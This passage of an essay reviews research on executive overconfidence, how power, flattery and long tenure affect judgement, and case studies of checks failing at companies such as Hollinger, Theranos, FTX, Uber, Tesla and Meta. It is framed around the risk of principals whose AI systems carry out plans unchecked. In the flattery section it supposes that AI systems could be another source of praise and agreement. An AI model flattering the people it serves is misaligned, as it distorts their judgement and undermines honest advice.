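Courts may also restrain overconfident executives. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* that shareholders were more likely to sue companies with overconfident executives, that Sarbanes-Oxley reduced the difference, and that the executives seemed to behave more moderately after a suit. The business judgment rule's protection for bad decisions made sincerely doesn't extend to misleading statements about how well those decisions are going.

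These studies of checks are more relevant to AI-empowered principals than the average effect of overconfidence is. Nearly every executive in the data was constrained by directors, lenders and courts, so the average shows only the harm they didn't prevent. Suppose one executive's overconfidence would cost his company $100 million a year if unchecked, and his board prevents 90 per cent of the loss. A second executive's would cost $20 million, and his board prevents half. A researcher would observe a loss of $10 million in both cases and might conclude that overconfidence is a minor problem. If both men then gained AI systems that carried out their plans without anyone able to object, the first would do five times as much damage as the second.

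Evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley and from strong boards suggests that checks on executives prevent a meaningful amount of the harm from overconfidence. But even the companies with weaker checks in these studies had shareholders who could sue and, in most cases, a board that could dismiss the chief executive. The studies therefore cannot show how much harm an overconfident person would do with no checks at all. Founder-controlled companies, which can be exempt from the rule on independent directors, are closer to having no checks.

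An overconfident executive is reluctant to sell shares in his company when he thinks they are underpriced, which limits his spending even if nobody around him has noticed that he is wrong. This limit disappears when he has plenty of cash. It also would not apply to an AI-empowered principal whose systems earned enough to pay for his plans.

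## Does holding power change an executive's judgement?

An executive may be overconfident before being promoted, or the job may make him so. Kaplan and colleagues' study of interviews with job candidates suggests that some of the overconfidence comes first, but that result rests on very few people. Other researchers have followed executives through repeated acquisitions and long tenures, and psychologists have given people small amounts of power in a laboratory to test its effects.

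Selection, change in office and removal of restraint would each produce bad decisions at a different time if it worked alone.

| Explanation | Before he gains control | Soon after | Years later | If a check returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bad traits already visible | Decisions as bad as the traits suggest | Much the same | Others block some bad decisions, but the traits remain |
| Change in office | Good judgement | Still good | Worse | Slow recovery, if any |
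| Removal of restraint | Good decisions, because others stop the bad ones | Worse at once | Much the same | Quick recovery |

Most studies observe an executive in only one or two of these columns.

### Overconfident from the start

Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, found that founders still running S&P 1500 companies were more overconfident than hired chief executives. They judged overconfidence from the tone of executives' tweets and remarks on calls with investors, their earnings forecasts, and how they handled their share options. According to Outlook Business' *Disposable confidence*, the researchers consider overconfidence part of founders' disposition and think investors overprice founders' companies because they fail to notice it. If they are right, part of the premium that Cremers and colleagues found at companies with young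 founders may have come from this overpricing.

Founders may well be overconfident from the start. Most new companies fail, so people who judge the odds correctly have less reason to start one. But a founder who runs an S&P 1500 company has also built a very successful business and often led it for many years, and either could have made him more confident. To separate these causes, researchers would have to measure founders' confidence when they start their companies and include those who later failed.

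*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* also linked founders to greater risk-taking, in a survey of Chinese chief executives. The link was weaker among younger executives and among those who chaired the board. If power made founders bolder, the link should have been stronger among board chairs. But chairing the board may embolden hired executives too, which would narrow the gap between them and founders.

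Boards may also prefer overconfident candidates, as Goel and Thakor's model predicts. In a master's thesis, Ding (2023) found that overconfident chief executives who left their jobs were more likely than others to become head of another company, and did so sooner. This was mainly true of those who left voluntarily, who tended to move to larger companies in the same industry. They were also more likely to improve the new company's performance, so the boards were not simply making a mistake by hiring them. But their confidence may have grown while they ran their previous companies. If running one company makes a person overconfident, and the overconfidence helps him get a bigger one, selection and change in office could reinforce each other.

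### Learning the wrong lesson from success

Matthew Billett and Yiming Qian's *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (2008) provides the best-known evidence that executives become overconfident in office. It traces the acquisitions that individual chief executives made from the 1980s to 2002. On average, a company's value did not change when its chief executive announced his first deal. It fell by an average of 1.5 per cent when he announced a later one, according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*. Executives whose earlier deals had gone well were more likely to buy again, but their earlier success did not make the new deals better.

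Billett and Qian explain this by self-attribution bias, the habit of crediting success to one's own skill and blaming failure on luck. Suppose half of all executives are good at acquisitions and succeed seven times in ten, while the other half succeed five times in ten. An executive with three successes and three failures should put the chance that he is one of the good ones at 37 per cent, down from 50 per cent before he made any acquisitions. If he dismisses the failures as bad luck, he puts it at 73 per cent. Each further success raises that figure and no failure lowers it, so he grows more confident with experience whether or not he is good at acquisitions.

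Executives also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before their first. Someone who expects a deal to lose money has no reason to do that, so Billett and Qian think these executives believed in their plans.

There are at least three other ways to get the same pattern:

- An executive may buy the best target first and have only worse ones left.
- Executives who make many deals may have been a different sort from the beginning.
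- Investors may see the later deals coming.

Petmezas and Doukas (2007), in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, tested whether frequent buyers were a different type of company to begin with. They found that companies making five or more deals within three years gained less from those deals than from first deals. After accounting for companies' choice to buy so often, they found no support for the idea that the type of company explained the difference.

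The third possibility, that investors already expected the later deals, is harder to dismiss. Suppose investors think there is an 80 per cent chance that a frequent buyer will soon make a deal worth $10 million to its shareholders. The share price already includes $8 million of that gain, so the company's value rises by only $2 million when it announces the deal. If the deal is worth only $5 million, the company's value falls by $3 million even though the deal still benefits shareholders. Tunyi (2020), in *Revisiting acquirer returns*, found that poor reactions to acquisitions were confined to deals that investors had strongly expected. Buyers who surprised investors gained between 5.4 and 7.5 per cent over the seven days around the bid. Investors would expect another deal from a chief executive with a run of successful acquisitions. Anticipation could therefore account for some of the 1.5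 per cent, but it doesn't explain why executives bought more of their own companies' shares before the later deals.

Some related evidence is unreliable. In 2015 the *Journal of Accounting Research* published an *Expression of Concern* about a 2012 article on self-serving attribution and overconfident earnings forecasts, because one section relied on another researcher's survey data, which nobody could independently verify.

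### Long years in office

In 1991 the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Gregory Fukutomi proposed that a chief executive's time in office has seasons. He first learns the job and experiments, then settles on a way of running the company and elaborates it. In the last season he has more power than ever but learns less and cares less. Roberto (2023), in a blog post, quotes a description of such executives as bored and tired but having learnt to hide it. Because of this pattern, Hambrick and Fukutomi expected companies to perform worst at the beginning and end of a long tenure. In a 2001 study of the heads of the big Hollywood studios, Danny Miller and Jamal Shamsie found that the longer a head stayed, the less he experimented with the kinds of film he made, and that the studio's financial results first rose and then fell.

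Schmid, Brochet and colleagues (2021), in *CEO Tenure and Firm Value*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, using S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2017. On average, a company's value relative to its assets rose for more than a decade after a chief executive took over and began to fall after about 14 years. The timing of the peak is approximate, and an earlier draft of the study (Brochet, Limbach and colleagues, 2019) put it at 10 to 12 years.

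Long-serving executives differ from others in many ways, partly because boards dismiss the bad ones early. The researchers therefore also looked at executives who died suddenly, since such deaths have little to do with how the company is doing and the successor always starts with no time in the job. Share prices tended to fall when a recently appointed executive died and to rise when a long-serving one did. Investors apparently thought many long-serving executives had become less valuable to their companies than a newcomer would be.

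This pattern could have nothing to do with power. An executive hired to expand a chain of shops may be the wrong person once customers move online, even if his judgement is as good as ever. In the 2019 draft, company value peaked 8.6 years into an executive's tenure in fast-changing industries and 13.8 years into it in slow-changing ones. It peaked after about 10 years for executives with narrow experience who were promoted from within, but kept rising with tenure for those with broad experience or hired from outside. In a post also titled *CEO Tenure and Firm Value*, which summarises the published version, Limbach calls the changing match between executive and company a main driver of the rise and fall in value.

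Weaker restraint seems to make the decline start sooner. Boards tend to give successful executives more power over time, for example by letting them chair the board. Brochet and colleagues used an index of how exposed companies were to takeover under changing state laws, and found that value began to fall earlier at the better-protected companies. But value also rose and then fell at exposed companies, so protection can't be the whole explanation. If Baker is right that these laws changed little, the index may also reflect some other difference between the companies.

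Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, found that company value, profits, and the quality of acquisitions and financial reporting also rise and then fall with directors' time on the board. Most directors work part-time and don't run the company, so power over subordinates is an unlikely cause of the decline. They may become stale, or grow too friendly with the executives they oversee. A rise and fall over the years is therefore not by itself a sign that power has changed anyone.

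Studies of tenure and of repeated acquisitions also differ on when judgement declines. Limbach, Schmid and Scholz (2015), in *All good things come to an end*, found that investors' reactions to a chief executive's acquisitions improved with his tenure at first and later worsened, while the executives Billett and Qian studied did worse from their second deal on. Both findings can hold if an executive learns about his company over time but becomes overconfident after an early success.

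On average, companies part with their chief executives at about the right time. In the 2019 draft, chief executives who lasted beyond their first three years left after 11 years on average, close to the draft's estimate of the peak. But a founder with a majority of the votes can stay as long as he likes.

### How flattery works

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, give the most detailed account of how an executive's position could damage their judgement. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 American companies with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. They also received replies from 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with these executives. The final sample was 451 chief executives, whose companies they followed for several years.

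The process they describe has several steps.

1. A chief executive gains standing among his peers. Park and colleagues measured this by seats on company and charity boards, degrees from elite universities and memberships of exclusive clubs. Such a person can recommend others for good jobs, so people compete for his favour.
2. People praise him and agree with him more than they mean to. The average respondent had complimented the chief executive's strategic insight in a slightly exaggerated way 3.64 times in the past year, and had agreed with his view on strategy without fully sharing it 3.31 times. Those with lower standing than the executive did this more.
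3. He believes them. People recognise flattery easily when someone aims it at others, but are less suspicious when they receive it themselves. They search their memories for evidence that the praise is true, and one compliment seems to confirm another. The praise also comes from experienced executives, who seem qualified to judge. Skilled flatterers disguise it, for instance by asking for advice.
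4. He overrates himself. The researchers asked each chief executive to compare his strategic judgement and leadership with those of other heads of large companies, then subtracted the average rating that the other respondents gave him. Those who received more flattery had a larger gap.
5. The company does badly and he keeps his strategy. An executive who is sure of his judgement is likely to blame the market, or staff who carried out the plan poorly. Among companies with poor results, those whose heads overrated themselves more changed strategy less.
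6. The poor results continue, and the board becomes more likely to dismiss him. At companies that were already doing badly, receiving substantially more flattery than average (one standard deviation more) raised the chance of dismissal by 64 per cent.

The flattery came mostly from directors and from managers at other companies. Subordinates also flattered, but they were a small part of the people around most chief executives, and excluding them did not change the results. The researchers also counted how often colleagues gave each executive negative information, on subjects such as performance and competitors, and found that flattered executives heard no less of it. These executives seem to have received the warnings and explained them away, so a chief executive who insists on hearing bad news may still fail to act on it.

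The effects are moderate. Flattery and overrating oneself had a correlation of 0.24, so before any adjustment flattery accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in how much executives overrate themselves. Executives who think highly of themselves may also attract more flattery. Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for Chatterjee and Hambrick's measure of narcissism and, in the 313 cases where they knew it, for how much the executive had overrated himself a year earlier. The results held, though a survey can never fully exclude such explanations. The study covers only American companies.

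Flattery was weakly linked to tenure and depended more on an executive's standing, which can rise quickly. It therefore explains a sudden change after promotion or fame better than it explains the slow decline after 14 years. Boards also limited the damage by dismissing some of the flattered executives whose companies kept doing badly. A founder who controls the board can receive the same praise and persist with the same failing strategy without being dismissed. AI systems could be another source of praise and agreement.

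### Experiments on power

Company data can't show what power does to an average person, because average people don't run large companies. Experimenters can assign power at random, so that those who receive it start out no different from those who don't.

Nathanael Fast, Niro Sivanathan, Nicole Mayer and Adam Galinsky published five such experiments in 2012. In some, participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone else, a common way to make people feel powerful. In another, the researchers assigned them to powerful or powerless roles. Participants who felt powerful overrated what they knew and lost money by betting on it. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful participants feel incompetent in their role. The researchers concluded that people become overconfident when they feel powerful, and that a powerful position alone is not enough.

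These results are consistent with power changing an executive's judgement. The last one is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that doubt about one's competence protects against the effect. But recalling power for an hour is very different from running a company for a decade, and the participants risked only small sums and answered to nobody for the result.

Several prominent findings in this field have not held up. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, from a study of 42 people, that holding an expansive posture for a couple of minutes changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people in 2015. Participants in expansive postures said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and willingness to take risks did not change. An earlier study by Galinsky and others found that people who recalled having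 power were worse at taking someone else's point of view. When many laboratories repeated it in a project called Many Labs 3, they found essentially no effect.

The failed replication in Many Labs 3 is the more worrying one for Fast's results, because that study used the same writing exercise as several of his experiments, and the exercise may not reliably change how people think. Failures to replicate one effect of power don't disprove another, but they are a reason to give less weight to all small experiments that used similar methods.

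### Hubris syndrome

In 2009 David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that power can cause a disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 symptoms, such as contempt for advice, excessive confidence in one's own judgement, and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. A diagnosis would require at least three, including one of five that they considered distinctive. They described the syndrome as an acquired condition that develops after someone has held great power for years with much success and little constraint, and that usually fades after the person loses power.

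David Owen and Jonathan Davidson based their proposal of hubris syndrome on biographies and other published accounts of American presidents and British prime ministers over about a century, without examining the leaders themselves. They thought that a few of these leaders had developed the syndrome, including David Lloyd George and Margaret Thatcher. Hubris syndrome is not an established psychiatric diagnosis. Biographers also know how a leader's career ended, and they are more likely to describe stubbornness as hubris if it ended badly. They may describe a leader who ignored advice and turned out to be right as a visionary.

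Half of the symptoms of hubris syndrome also belong to narcissistic personality disorder, which develops well before anyone becomes prime minister. Showing that office caused them would take good evidence of what a leader was like earlier in life. The claim that hubris fades when power ends doesn't show that power caused it either, because someone who had always despised advice might start to listen politely once he needed other people again. The idea is a reasonable starting point for research, but it adds little evidence that power changes people.

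### The same person before and after

Removing the checks on an executive can make his judgement seem to have worsened when it has not changed. Suppose a founder has ten large ideas a year, of which two are good. His board approves both good ones and stops seven of the eight bad ones, so three go ahead and two succeed. He then gains enough votes to ignore the board. All ten go ahead, and still only two succeed. His success rate falls from 67 per cent to 20 per cent, and outsiders conclude that his judgement has worsened, although his ideas are the same as before.

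To tell whether an executive's judgement changed or he only lost the board's checks, researchers would need to know what he proposed as well as what the company did. Board minutes would show this, but companies seldom release them. His public earnings forecasts might be a usable substitute, since others can later compare them with actual earnings. If his forecasts became more optimistic after he gained control, this would suggest that his judgement had changed. If they stayed as accurate while his acquisitions got worse, this would suggest that the loss of the board's checks was the cause. The test would be imperfect, because other people in the company help to prepare forecasts, and he might let fewer of them correct him.

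Companies that adopt dual-class shares after listing offer a chance to test whether power changes a founder's judgement, because the founder's control increases on a known date. Kim and colleagues studied such companies, but they measured market value and patents, not judgement. The companies' value rose at first, which is evidence against the founder's decisions suddenly getting much worse once nobody could overrule him. The gain then slowly disappeared, which could mean that his judgement gradually changed or that he found more ways to benefit himself over time.

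The studies of changing checks on hired managers, by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Banerjee and his co-authors, come closest to isolating the effect of removing restraint. Overconfident executives made better acquisitions after Sarbanes-Oxley, but this doesn't show whether power had permanently damaged their judgement. Stronger boards could have improved the decisions by changing the executives' minds, or by blocking their plans or replacing them, which would work even if the damage was permanent. None of these studies measured one person's judgement before and after he became impossible to overrule, which is the case that matters most for AI-empowered principals.

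### Worse judgement or worse values

Almost all of this evidence is about executives' judgement rather than their values. One can get worse without the other, so someone who becomes a worse judge of his own plans may still want good things for other people, and someone whose values get worse may be an excellent judge of how to get what he wants. Overpaying for companies, clinging to a failed strategy and losing bets on one's own knowledge are mistakes, and the person who makes them often loses too. Billett and Qian found no sign of sinister motives.

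The remedies also differ. An executive who means well but is wrong might listen to a good adviser or to accurate predictions from an AI system, although the flattery results suggest he may explain away unwelcome information. If an executive has stopped caring about others, better information would only make him more effective.

The share purchases that Billett and Qian studied can't test values in this wider sense. An executive who buys his own company's shares before an acquisition shows that he expects shareholders to gain, but not whether he cares about the workers who would lose their jobs. The betting experiments have the same limit, because only the participant stood to lose.

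The 2019 draft on tenure has the closest thing to evidence about honesty. Brochet and colleagues found that the longer chief executives stayed, the more their companies smoothed reported earnings, making profits look steadier than they were. The quality of the companies' accounts rose and then fell, much as company value did. The researchers suspect that long-serving executives were hiding their declining performance to protect their jobs. That would be a worse fault than overconfidence, but it need not mean that holding power corrupted them, because an executive who was always willing to hide bad results has no reason to do so until he has some.

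## What happened in companies where nobody stopped the person in charge?

The executives who did the most damage don't stand out in averages over hundreds of companies, but they are probably the most useful warning about people with far more power. Courts, prosecutors and bankruptcy officials have reconstructed several of their cases in detail. People remember these cases because they ended badly, so they can show how checks fail but not how often.

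### Hollinger

Conrad Black ran Hollinger International, an American-listed company that owned the *Chicago Sun-Times* and London's *Daily Telegraph*, and controlled it through a pyramid of companies and shares with ten votes each. He owned about 65 per cent of a private company, which owned about 78 per cent of a Canadian holding company, which had about 73 per cent of Hollinger International's votes and 30 per cent of its equity. His claim on the profits was therefore about 15 per cent (0.65 × 0.78 × 0.30), so each dollar that moved from the company to him cost him about 15 cents.

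Black's deputy, David Radler, and a few other executives knew where the money went. When the company sold local newspapers, for example, part of the price went to Black, Radler and their associates personally, in return for promising not to compete with the buyers. A special committee of the board, advised by a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the American markets regulator), reported in 2004 that insiders had taken more than $400 million in seven years, about 95 per cent of the company's adjusted net income. It also criticised the audit committee, which could have refused the payments, for approving them without examining them.

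The inquiry began only after a minority shareholder, the investment firm Tweedy, Browne, asked about the payments in 2003. Black resigned as chief executive that November, but he still held nearly three-quarters of the votes. He used them to rewrite the bylaws so that the board could not interfere with the planned sale of his holding company. In February 2004 a Delaware judge struck down the new bylaws and blocked the sale.

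A jury convicted Black of fraud and obstruction of justice in 2007. After appeals, one fraud count and the obstruction count stood, and he served a 42-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in 2019. Black has always denied wrongdoing. The $400 million figure comes from the special committee, and the criminal convictions concerned far smaller sums.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. According to the journalist John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), each of her shares carried 100 votes from late 2013, which gave her more than 99 per cent of all votes.

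Laboratory staff knew the company's machines were unreliable. One of them, Tyler Shultz, wrote to Holmes about the problem in 2014 and left soon afterwards. He also warned his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the board, but his grandfather believed Holmes.

Carreyrou reports that in 2008 two executives told a director that Holmes was exaggerating the company's expected revenue. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in about two hours, and both executives soon lost their jobs. She received the 100-vote shares five years later, so the extra votes didn't cause the exaggeration, but they ended the board's power to do anything about it.

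Former laboratory worker Erika Cheung wrote to federal inspectors in September 2015, and Carreyrou's first article appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* a month later. The inspectors found practices that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and Theranos withdrew two years of results from its own machines. In 2018 Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its claims, and gave up her voting control. The company closed that year. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors and acquitted her of defrauding patients, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Investors had put in more than $700 million. Some patients received wrong test results, a harm that would not appear in any measure of company value.

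### WeWork

WeWork, which rented offices and sublet them by the desk, itself disclosed the power of its founder, Adam Neumann, and his dealings with the company when it filed to sell shares to the public in August 2019. Each of his shares would carry 20 votes. He had leased buildings he partly owned to the company, and it had given him shares worth $5.9 million for the right to the word "We". He later returned those shares. If he died, his wife would help to choose his successor.

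WeWork's private investors could have insisted on limits, but they kept putting in money at rising prices, and the Japanese group SoftBank valued the company at $47 billion in January 2019. Public investors would not pay close to that. The banks discussed a valuation less than a third as high, and Neumann cut his votes to ten per share and then to three. Six weeks after the company filed to go public, he resigned as chief executive under pressure from directors and SoftBank.

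WeWork abandoned the listing and dismissed about 2,400 people, and it went bankrupt in 2023. SoftBank bore much of the loss. It agreed to an exit package for Neumann that newspapers reported to be worth up to $1.7 billion, although he later received less. Prosecutors did not charge him.

Investors marked down WeWork's shares, as Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts when a founder has costly privileges. But WeWork's losses also nearly equaled its revenue, and SpaceX's investors accepted rules that protect its founder more strongly. Investors seem to mark down shares for a founder's privileges mainly when they already doubt his business.

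### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and owned 90 per cent of Alameda Research, a firm that traded on it. Three of his closest colleagues knew that Alameda was spending FTX customers' deposits, and they later pleaded guilty and testified against him. In 2019 one of them, Gary Wang, changed the exchange's software so that Alameda's account, unlike other customers' accounts, could fall below zero. The change did not need approval from anyone in a bank or an accounts department.

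Hardly anyone at FTX was in a position to object. John Ray, who took over the group in bankruptcy and had earlier managed what was left of Enron, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. Outside investors had put in almost $2 billion without insisting on a working board.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX itself had created. A rival exchange said it would sell its holding of the token, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of all seven charges, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He denied committing fraud. The judge put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion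 for lenders. The bankruptcy managers later recovered enough to repay most customers what their holdings had been worth on the day of the filing, but many of those coins had since risen sharply in price.

### Uber

Travis Kalanick, co-founder and chief executive of the taxi company Uber, is the counterexample, because investors removed him. One of them, the venture capital firm Benchmark, said in a lawsuit that he held about 10 per cent of the equity and 16 per cent of the votes. He also had the right to fill three of the eleven board seats.

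Uber's staff knew about its problems first. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, wrote that she had reported sexual harassment to the personnel department and that it had protected the man responsible. The board hired a former attorney general to investigate, and Uber dismissed more than 20 people. In June five investors with about 40 per cent of the votes demanded that Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, resign, and he did so within a day.

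Travis Kalanick kept his seat on Uber's board after he resigned as chief executive in 2017. Benchmark, an investor, sued to cancel his right to fill three board seats, alleging that he had obtained it by concealing misconduct. He denied this, and in September he filled two of the seats without consulting the other directors. Benchmark dropped the case when SoftBank invested, at a price about 30 per cent below Uber's previous valuation, and Uber moved to one vote per share. Uber later paid $148 million to settle state claims that it had hidden a 2016 theft of customers' data, and gave the self-driving company Waymo shares worth $245 million to settle a claim over stolen trade secrets.

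The investors succeeded because Kalanick had no majority and only five of them were needed, so they could organise quickly. At a company with SpaceX's rules, their letter would have had no force. Support from staff can matter as much as votes. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 but took him back within days, after most employees threatened to leave.

### Tesla's pay award

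Elon Musk held 21.9 per cent of Tesla's votes in January 2018, when the board granted him the largest pay award in public market history. The award offered him options on 12 per cent of the company, in twelve equal parts, if Tesla's market value rose from about $50 billion to $650 billion and the company met revenue or profit targets. He could gain up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median award to comparable chief executives.

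The directors who were supposed to bargain with Musk had close ties to him. McCormick (2024) found in the trial judgment, *Tornetta v. Musk*, that the chairman of the pay committee had known Musk for 15 years and that another member regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. The company lawyer who carried proposals between Musk and the directors had been Musk's divorce lawyer. "We were not on different sides of things", the chairman testified. Musk changed the timetable or the terms shortly before six of the ten meetings where directors discussed his pay plan.

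McCormick thought the directors had failed to ask whether Tesla needed to pay Musk at all. He had no plans to leave, and his existing shares would gain over $10 billion for every $50 billion added to the company's value. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother cast 73 per cent of their votes for the award, but she ruled that Tesla had misled them by calling some of the directors independent.

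After the judge cancelled Musk's pay award in January 2024, Tesla sent shareholders a copy of her ruling and asked them to vote again. A majority of the shares not held by Musk and his brother backed the award a second time. The judge refused to change her decision, holding that a vote after the judgment could not fix the problem and that Tesla's new account to shareholders was also misleading, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation*.

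In *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay award because cancelling it would have left him unpaid for six years of work that met every target. The court gave the plaintiff $1 in damages and cut his lawyers' fee from $345 million. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) notes that the court did not decide whether the award was fair or whether the second shareholder vote had validly approved it.

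Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Lofty Promises After $1 Trillion Tesla Payday* reports that the board granted Musk an interim award worth about $30 billion while the appeal was pending. In November 2025 shareholders approved a further award of up to $1 trillion, with more than 75 per cent of the votes cast in favour. Manifest's *Tesla Trillion* (2025) describes the same structure of twelve parts, each worth 1 per cent of the shares, with targets that start at a market value of $2 trillion.

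Nobody can know for certain whether Musk would have done the same work without the 2018 award. If he would have, the other shareholders gave away up to $55.8 billion for nothing; if not, they gave him a small part of a very large gain. They voted for the award twice, the second time after reading the judge's criticisms, so it is hard to say that an executive overruled the owners. It was the directors who failed to check him, and only a lawsuit revealed this. The shareholder who sued owned nine shares. Tesla, now a Texas company, has since adopted the 3 per cent ownership threshold for such suits.

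### Meta and child safety

Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each, which give him a majority of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2023 a group of American states sued the company. They alleged that it had designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and had misled the public about the risks (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta denies the allegations.

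At the trial, which began on 18 August 2026, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar testified that the company's internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences far more often than it admitted, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The states also alleged that Zuckerberg had personally rejected a plan to ban image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The trial ended before a verdict, so no court has ruled on that claim. In June the judge had found genuine disputes of fact over deception, harmful design and Meta's knowledge of users under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). She did rule that Meta had not met the parental-consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, if that law applied.

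Meta's shareholders voted on child-safety proposals each year from 2021 to 2024, and all of the proposals failed. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), a filing by the group behind the proposals, estimates that they won between 54 and 59 per cent of the votes not held by management each year. That estimate looks reasonable. PRI's *Child Safety Online at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a record kept by a network of investors, gives one such proposal 18.46 per cent of all votes. The 2026 figures in *Meta AGM Results*, on the corpgov blog, imply that Zuckerberg cast about 69 per cent of the votes that year. If he cast a similar share in the earlier vote, the proposal won about 60 per cent of everyone else's votes.

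But the 2026 proposal for a report on linking executives' pay to child safety won only 3.4 per cent of all votes and 11.1 per cent of those not held by Zuckerberg, so it would have failed under any share structure. A proposal for one vote per share won 85.2 per cent of the votes not held by Zuckerberg. Investors clearly wanted the power to overrule him, but it is less clear that they would have used it to protect children. The earlier proposals were for Meta to set targets and publish figures, not to redesign its products.

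State prosecutors got Meta to make changes after shareholders had failed to. Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, and the judge approved the settlement the same day. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. An independent auditor will report to the states. Meta admits no wrongdoing.

Reports of the settlement amount differ because some of the money depends on other companies and Texas has its own agreement. The main group of states will receive between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years, and Texas will receive more than $1 billion in addition, according to *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* in The Kerr County Lead, a Texas news site that Meta helped to fund. According to Meta's own figures in Scientific American, it must pay $12.7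 billion and will pay another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and match the sum.

The four states at the trial had sought roughly $200 billion (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). Meta earned about $16 billion in its latest quarter, and a Stanford law professor told NPR that the settlement was "hardly a body blow". Thousands of claims by families and school districts continue. According to the privacy group EPIC, a Los Angeles jury had already found Meta and YouTube negligent in March, and New Mexico had won a separate judgment of nearly $1 billion in August.

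Meta's rivals face similar lawsuits and compete for the same teenagers' time, so Zuckerberg's control may not explain Meta's conduct. But the founders of Snap and of Google, which owns YouTube, also hold most of the votes in their companies, so none of these cases shows what a company with ordinary shareholders would have done.

### Frauds without a founder in control

Enron, an energy company, had no controlling shareholder. In 1999 its directors set aside its conflict-of-interest rules so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that traded with the company. The partnerships hid losses and paid him at least $30 million. In 2000 *Chief Executive* magazine ranked Enron's board among the five best in America. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after journalists raised questions and lenders lost confidence in it, and its shareholders lost about $60 billion. A Senate subcommittee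 concluded in 2002 that the directors had seen many warnings over several years and ignored them.

So having ordinary checks can turn out as badly as having none. To judge whether founder control makes fraud more likely, we need to know how common fraud is in general, but most fraud probably stays hidden. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2023) estimates the hidden part using the 2002 collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. After the collapse, new auditors and suspicious investors examined the accounts of all Andersen's clients. These clients had seemed no more dishonest than other companies before then, so any extra fraud found among them was probably due to the closer look.

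For example, fraud might come to light at 9 per cent of former Andersen clients and 3 per cent of other companies over the same period. If the two groups were equally dishonest, ordinary scrutiny would be catching at most a third of frauds. The three economists found a similar share, and they estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a plausible range of 7 to 14 per cent. The true figure could be higher, since even the new auditors must have missed some cases. Most of these frauds are misleading accounts or statements to investors, much milder than the fraud at FTX.

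Given that rate, a handful of scandals at founder-controlled companies is not evidence that founder control causes fraud. Four of the five founders above ran private companies, which publish far less about their finances than listed ones. Their investors may have missed things that public accounts would have revealed, regardless of who controlled the votes.

Vikramaditya Khanna, Han Kim and Yao Lu studied the effect of power more directly in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015). They measured how many of a company's top executives and directors had joined during the current chief executive's tenure, and so probably owed him their jobs. Companies with more of these people were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught, and the chief executive was less likely to lose his job if the fraud came out. Shared schools, former employers or clubs had no significant effect.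 This suggests that people keep quiet because they depend on the chief executive, rather than because they like or resemble him.

An executive who plans a fraud may choose colleagues who will go along with it, so the appointments need not have caused the dishonesty. But the lower chance of detection matters either way. A founder with most of the votes can choose every director, so he is at the extreme of this measure. If frauds at such companies stay hidden longer, counting exposed scandals will understate how common fraud is there.

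### Who stopped them, and how late

The table compares an early point at which someone who could have objected knew of the problem with the event that ended it.

| Company | Early warning | What ended it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinger | Payments to insiders begin, 1997 | A minority shareholder's questions, 2003 | About 6 years |
| Theranos | Executives warn a director, 2008 | Former staff, press and inspectors, 2015–16 | About 7 years |
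| WeWork | Press reports on Neumann's leases, January 2019 | Buyers refuse the price, September 2019 | 8 months |
| FTX | Software change for Alameda, 2019 | Press report, then customers withdraw, 2022 | About 3 years |
| Uber | Fowler complains to the company, 2015 | Her public account, then investors, 2017 | Under 2 years |
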